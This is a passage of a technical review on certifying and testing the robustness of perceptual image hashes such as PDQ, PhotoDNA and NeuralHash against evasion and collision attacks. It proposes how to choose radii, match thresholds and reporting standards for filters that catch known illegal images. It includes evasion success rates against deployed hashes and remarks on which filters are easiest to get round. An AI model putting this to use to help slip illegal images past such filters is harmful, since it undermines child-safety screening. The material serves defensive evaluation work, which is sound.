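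The entropy values are weak evidence of the harm from a larger radius, because most of the loss, from 1.00 to 0.50, is already present at the smaller training radius. Going from 2/255 to 8/255 removes only another 0.07. Without a PDQ network trained on the same images at radius zero, we can't separate the effect of certified training on the initial drop from the effect of the choice of images or network.

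C-PDNA's 5.9% false-match rate is harder to attribute to digits, because the PhotoDNA networks in *CertPHash* were trained on photographs and portraits. It doesn't contradict the near-zero rate on COCO, since one study fixed the threshold and the other picked the best one. At 5.9%, comparing an ordinary upload with 1,000 stored hashes would produce about 59 false matches, which would be unworkable on a platform.

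Zero false matches in 2,000 pairs is also weak evidence that a hash is safe. NeuralHash had no false matches in the DualShield study, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several pairs of different faces with identical NeuralHash codes after hashing about 65,000 unmodified images, which form about two billion pairs. For PhotoDNA, they found different images with close hashes after about 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations, depending on the threshold. A test with 2,000 pairs can expose a collapsed hash, but it is far too small to measure the false match rate of a working one.

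## Choosing radii for a new evaluation

Studies that certify perceptual hashes also test them against perturbations far larger than the certified radii. Yang and colleagues certify their COCO networks up to an l2 radius of 0.2 but measure evasion at l2 norms of about 3.7. DualShield, the smoothing defence in *Double Down on Defense*, certifies a radius of about 0.3, while its tests allow norms of 40, 90 and 180. RD-PHash mixes the coefficients of PDQ or pHash so that fewer lie close to the cut-off between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues test it at l2 radii from 1 to 5 and leave certification to future work.

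These norms come from images of different sizes, so the next table converts them to RMS changes.

| Study | Image size | What the norm describes | l2 norm | RMS change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 64×64, colour | largest certified radius | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Yang and colleagues | 64×64, colour | evasion tests | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| *Double Down on Defense* | 512×512, colour | mean certified radius | 0.299 | 0.086 |
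| *Double Down on Defense* | 512×512, colour | evasion tests | 40, 90, 180 | 11.5, 25.9, 51.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | if 64×64, greyscale | bit-flipping tests | 1 to 5 | 4.0 to 19.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | if 512×512, colour | bit-flipping tests | 1 to 5 | 0.3 to 1.4 |

Jiang and colleagues do not state the image size at which they measure the norm. One row assumes the size of PDQ's internal greyscale image and the other that of a typical test picture, and the two rows differ by a factor of 14.

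Per pixel value, an l2 norm of 40 is only about a third larger than one of 3.7, although the raw norm is eleven times as large. The two studies do differ a lot in how far their tests go beyond their certified radii. Yang and colleagues test at 19 times their largest certified l2 radius, while DualShield's tests use 134 to 600 times its certified radius.

The gap in the COCO tests nearly disappears in l-infinity. The largest change to any pixel value averaged between 0.033 and 0.038, or 8.4 to 9.7 grey levels, just outside the certified radius of 8/255. Yang and colleagues had trained the attacked networks for l-infinity, so for these networks the tests used changes only slightly larger than those the proofs cover.

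### Evasion rates in the tests

Yang and colleagues raised the l2 limit until attacks on the ordinary network succeeded for nearly every image, then applied the same limit to the other networks.

| Network | Training radius | Evasion on COCO, l2 about 3.7 | Evasion on MNIST, l2 about 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasePHash | none | 89.24% | 99.12% |
| AdvPHash | 8/255 | 68.80% | 19.60% |
| CertPHash | 1/255 | 54.57% | 1.69% |
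| CertPHash | 2/255 | not reported | 0.00% |
| CertPHash | 4/255 | 18.69% | not reported |
| CertPHash | 8/255 | 1.01% | 0.00% |

Certified training also helps outside the certified ball. The rate on COCO falls from 89.24% to 1.01%, and a larger training radius helps more.

In the DualShield tests, the adversary knows the hash and the defence. The next table shows the published rates averaged over the eight hashes. The similarity scores compare the attacked images with the originals without a defence.

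| l2 limit | SSIM | LPIPS | Evasion, original hash | Evasion, smoothing only | Evasion, smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 180 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |

The smallest limit is already too large to tell the undefended hashes apart, because six of the eight fail on every image. They start to fail somewhere below 40, but the tests don't show where. The smoothing-only rates may also be too low, because the protocol describes attacks aimed at the original hashes and at the full defence, but none aimed at smoothing alone.

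*Double Down on Defense* does not explain why it uses 40, 90 and 180. But at 512×512, norms of 90 and 180 are almost exactly 0.10 and 0.20 per pixel, and Jain and colleagues report their evasion rates at 0.10.

Jiang and colleagues report the average share of hash bits that flip, not an evasion rate. RD-PHash reduces that share by up to 71%, but we can't calculate how many images evade matching without the results for each image. For example, suppose the PDQ threshold is 90 bits, which is 35% of the hash. If 30% of the bits flip in every image, no image evades matching. If 10% flip in half the images and 50% flip in the rest, the average is still 30%, but half the images evade matching.

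### What a small certificate adds

A certificate at radius 0.2 covers even perturbations that no current attack can find, while an attack test at radius 3.7 covers only those the attack tries. Running both on the same images is a useful check, because if an attack succeeds within the certified radius, the proof, the code or the stated radius is wrong.

At radii between the two, neither method settles how many digits are safe. The digit network trained at 2/255 has no certificates at 8/255, yet no attack with an l2 norm of about 2.3 evaded it. Every perturbation within 8/255 of a digit image has an l2 norm of at most 0.88, so the attacks could have used any of them. Based on the certificates alone, the true share of safe digits could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The attacks suggest that it is close to 100%, but a better search could lower that estimate.

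A small certified radius is also a poor predictor of robustness to large changes. With hardening, HybridHash and SimDINO both have a mean certified radius of 0.2993. At an l2 limit of 180, attacks evade HybridHash on 3.0% of images and SimDINO on 98.3%. The certified radius fails to distinguish the two partly because 0.2993 is the ceiling set by the number of votes, but even an exact radius near 0.3 would not measure robustness to changes 600 times as large.

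A certificate also doesn't protect against edits that move the picture, such as cropping. Hardening and smoothing SSCD, another of the eight hashes, raised its certified radius but made it much easier to evade by cropping. For pictures cropped to 90% of their width and height, the share of missed copies rose from 2.0% to 79.3%.

### Published advice on threat models

Advice on choosing radii predates certified hashing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends stating the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities precisely, plotting results over a range of perturbation sizes, and checking that an attack succeeds against every image when the perturbation size is unlimited. An attack that fails this check is probably weak.

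DualShield's tests show why this check is useful. Adversaries who could only submit images and see their scores never evaded the unprotected C-PDNA, even at a limit of 180. Adversaries who knew the network evaded it on 82.7% of images at a limit of 40 and on all images at 90. The first adversaries therefore failed because their search was weak, not because the hash was robust.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question the assumption that attackers must keep their changes imperceptible in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They separate attackers who need an indistinguishable image from those who only need to preserve the original's content. People trying to get a known illegal picture past a hash filter belong to the second group.

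In *Position*, an ICML paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) criticise how researchers present certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the decision stays the same, but it doesn't show that the decision is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate for the wrong answer. They also warn that users who hear "guarantee" may drop other protections, even though the usual norms don't cover rotations or shifts.

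How far this criticism applies to hashing depends on where the ball is centred. Yang and colleagues centre it on the unaltered known image, so the certificate describes the distance an evader has to cover, provided the evader starts from that image and not a cropped copy. DualShield centres the ball on the upload. If an altered copy has already evaded the filter, the same procedure can certify the answer "no match", which is useless to the platform.

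Cullen and colleagues write that certificates can help an attacker because they show where no perturbation can succeed. They recommend sharing certificates only with people trusted with the model. A platform could publish rates over a test set and keep the radius of each database entry secret. If those radii were public, an uploader could look for the entries with the smallest ones.

### How realistic limits change the result

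Madden and colleagues argue that earlier studies judged deployed hashes too harshly by ignoring realistic limits. Their evasion test counts a success only if the distortion is below 0.1 per pixel, the hash changes by a set share of its bits, and the adversary needs no more than about 5,000 queries to the hash. The table gives the highest success rate among the six methods they tried on 100 ImageNet pictures.

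| Hash | At least 10% of bits | At least 20% of bits | At least 30% of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |

They focus on the last column and conclude that the hashes are notably robust. This holds for PDQ at a lenient threshold, but hardly for PhotoDNA at 92%. The conclusion also depends on which thresholds platforms use. At the PDQ developers' limit of 30, or 12% of the bits, the success rate against PDQ would be between 10% and 64%.

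The limit on queries matters just as much. Jain and colleagues evaded PDQ on 73.4% of images at the same distortion, although they had to move the hash slightly further. According to Madden and colleagues, the attack took up to eight million queries. A limit of 5,000 queries is realistic for a hash that runs only on a company's servers, but not for PDQ, because its code is public and anyone can run it as often as they like.

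The case for stating limits is still sound. Jain and colleagues raised the permitted distortion until the attack worked, and so reached a success rate of 99.9% or more for every hash. That rate alone is little evidence about robustness, since anyone can evade a filter by changing a picture enough. The rates at 0.10 per pixel are more informative, but that limit is generous, since images perturbed by nearly that much in the DualShield tests had an SSIM of only 0.33. Jain and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible. They were smoother than those in the DualShield tests, which may have made them less conspicuous, but an evaluator should test this on viewers.

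### A design for a 64×64 colour hash

Suppose a platform wants to evaluate a new hash network that takes 64×64 colour images, and is mainly concerned about people who upload altered copies of known illegal pictures.

The evaluator first has to decide how much visible change to allow, and can set this limit with a short viewing test. For evasion, people view original and altered pictures side by side, and the limit is the largest radius at which nearly everyone still recognises the content. For collisions, where the change may have to go unnoticed, the test is whether people can see it.

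The evaluator next takes a few thousand pictures, applies the ordinary edits that the filter has to tolerate, and records the l-infinity and l2 norms of each change along with the hash distance. The evaluator can use the edits from the DualShield tests, which include JPEG compression at qualities from 95 to 40, brightness factors from 0.70 to 1.30, and rotations of 2 to 10 degrees. Even the milder edits make large changes to pixel values. For example, multiplying the brightness by 1.15 raises a mid-grey value by 19 levels.

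Edits that leave the picture in place, such as compression, help put the radii in scale, and the evaluator should report which of these edits fall outside the certified radius. Rotation and cropping need separate tests with their own miss rates. Madden and colleagues rotated 1,000 pictures by random angles, and for each of the three hashes, rotation changed at least 30% of the hash bits in at least 96% of the copies. If a filter misses rotated copies this often, uploaders have little need for a carefully chosen perturbation.

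For l-infinity, the radii 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 make the results comparable with published ones. The evaluator should also add 16/255 and 32/255, because pictures can stay recognisable at these radii and collisions became common between 16/255 and 32/255 in the tests on celebrity portraits.

The l2 radii should form two series:

| Series | l2 radii at 64×64, colour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
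| Certifiable size | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | comparison with published certificates; 0.25 also covers rounding to whole grey levels |
| Matched RMS | 0.43, 0.87, 1.74, 3.48, 6.96, 13.9 | same RMS change as the l-infinity radii from 1/255 to 32/255 |

A proof at an unrounded matched radius would also cover the corresponding l-infinity cube. Bound propagation may fail at radii well below 0.43, and then only attack tests can fill the second series. Smoothing might certify larger radii. With 5,000 votes, certifying 0.43 on the thumbnail requires noise with a standard deviation of about 37 grey levels, and the evaluator would have to check that the hash still works with that much noise.

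### Setting the match threshold

It is better to derive the match threshold from the number of false matches the platform can handle than to take it from earlier papers, as evaluators usually do. It is also better to set the threshold before computing any certificates.

Suppose 10 million pictures arrive each day, the database holds 100,000 hashes, and reviewers can deal with 1,000 false matches a day. Then at most one harmless upload in 10,000 may match. For rates this small,

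false matches per upload ≈ database size × false matches per pair

so the rate per pair must not exceed one in a billion.

Jain and colleagues provide figures for the original PDQ, from 500,000 ImageNet pictures compared with a database of 100,000. They estimate how many of the 4.5 billion images shared daily on WhatsApp the filter would flag wrongly. Dividing their estimates by 4.5 billion gives the approximate share of uploads:

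| PDQ threshold | Wrongly flagged images per day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | about 1 million | 0.02% |
| 85 | about 130 million | 2.9% |
| 90 | about 1.6 billion | 36% |

Even a threshold of 70 would produce about twice as many false matches as the example allows. With a database of 500,000, the false match rate at 70 rises to 0.11%. At 90, the threshold Yang and colleagues use for their PDQ networks, more than a third of all uploads would match something in the database. Their networks are not PDQ itself and could have different false match rates, but an evasion certificate for PDQ at 90 would apply to a filter that no large platform could run.

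A threshold this lenient also makes it unclear what counts as evasion. Jain and colleagues found that with a database of 500,000 and a threshold of 90, only 23.4% of the altered pictures escaped detection by PDQ. Many of the others no longer matched their own original but happened to match an unrelated entry. An evaluator should count these as evasions, because the same chance matches also flag harmless pictures.

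An evaluator needs three billion independent pairs with no false match to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a billion. Comparing 30,000 new pictures with 100,000 database entries gives three billion pairs, but they aren't fully independent because each picture appears in many of them, so the evaluator should use more.

Each network needs its own threshold. If certified training has pulled all the hashes closer together, the threshold must be lower to meet the false match target, which also shrinks the certified radii. C-PDQ matched every unrelated pair in the DualShield study, so it would need a much stricter threshold to meet this target and would probably lose most of its certificates.

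### Sweeping the radius

With the threshold fixed, the evaluator searches for the largest radius that the verifier can certify for each image. Bisecting the range from 0 to 64/255 eight times locates this radius to within a quarter of a grey level. This takes eight verifications per image, twice as many as the usual four-column table, and yields the whole curve instead of four points. If the verifier still certifies some images at 64/255, the evaluator has to extend the range, since stopping there would hide the differences between those images.

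The same sweep should include a network trained at radius zero on the same images, to separate the effect of certified training from the effects of the images and the threshold.

Attack tests then use the same images, threshold and radii, and continue to larger radii until they succeed against nearly every image. Plotting the share of images that survive at each radius gives a second curve above the certified one. The true share of safe images lies between the two curves, apart from sampling error if the certificates come from smoothing. Where the curves are close together, the true share is known closely. Narrowing a wide gap requires a tighter verifier or a stronger attack.

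Collision rates belong on the same chart as evasion rates, at the same threshold and radii. To measure them, the evaluator tries to make harmless images match database entries and reports the share that succeed, starting with the false matches at radius zero. The chart will then show if a network improves on evasion but gets worse on collisions.

### One number or a curve

Papers usually summarize such a curve by either the certified rate at a fixed radius or the mean certified radius. These two measures can rank hashes in opposite order. Suppose hash A has a certified radius of 0.12 for each of 100 images, while hash B has a certified radius of 0.30 for 60 of the images and no certificate for the other 40.

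| Measure | Hash A | Hash B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified rate at 0.1 | 100% | 60% |
| Certified rate at 0.2 | 0% | 60% |
| Mean certified radius | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Radius reached by 95% of images | 0.12 | 0 |

Hash A wins at 0.1 and hash B at 0.2. The mean favours B, because it equals the area under the curve:

mean radius = ∫ CNER(r) dr, from r = 0 upwards

An image with a very large radius can therefore make up for several with none. This is bad for a filter, because extra margin on one illegal picture doesn't help catch another. The full curve shows that A is better up to 0.12 and B beyond it, and that B leaves 40 images without any proof.

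The DualShield results contain a reversal of this kind. With bound propagation, C-PDQ has certificates for 90.7% of pairs at 0.1 and none at 0.2, with a mean radius of 0.1282. NeuralHash with smoothing alone has certificates for 63.7% at 0.1 and 51.3% at 0.2, with a mean radius of 0.1685. C-PDQ is therefore ahead at 0.1 but behind at 0.2 and in mean radius. This example doesn't show which hash is better, because the certificates are of different kinds and may refer to different image sizes.

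Averaging attack results over several radii causes a similar problem. DualShield's headline evasion rate of 11.8% is the mean over limits of 40, 90 and 180. Dropping the largest limit would lower it to 2.3% without any change to the defence.

A single number is still useful for comparing many hashes. The best candidate is the certified rate at a radius chosen before the experiment, because its meaning is clear and the evaluator can't pick the radius to suit the result. Evaluators should report it alongside the curve, together with the radius reached by 95% of images, which shows whether a group of images has little or no protection.

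### What to state with a radius

Readers can interpret a radius only if they know how the evaluator measured it and what decision it protects. A report of results should give:

- the norm, and whether the evaluator divided it by the square root of the number of pixel values;
- the image size, the number of colour channels and the range of the pixel values, with the radius as an exact fraction where possible;
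- whether the radius applies before or after resizing, rounding and standardisation;
- the distance between hashes, the match threshold, and whether the system rounds the outputs to bits before comparing them;
- the false match rate at that threshold, with the number and kind of unrelated pairs tested;
- the training radius and the verification radius;
- whether the ball surrounds the stored image or the upload, and which of the two the adversary may change;
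- the verifier and any cap on its search, or for smoothing the noise level, the number of votes and the confidence level;
- for attack tests, the adversary's knowledge and number of queries, the distortion actually reached, and what counted as a success;
- the number and source of the test images, and how the evaluator treated copies that failed to match before any perturbation.

Yang and colleagues report most of this for their COCO networks, but they don't report the false match rate at their threshold of 1,800. A platform would need to know that rate before using one of the networks as a filter.
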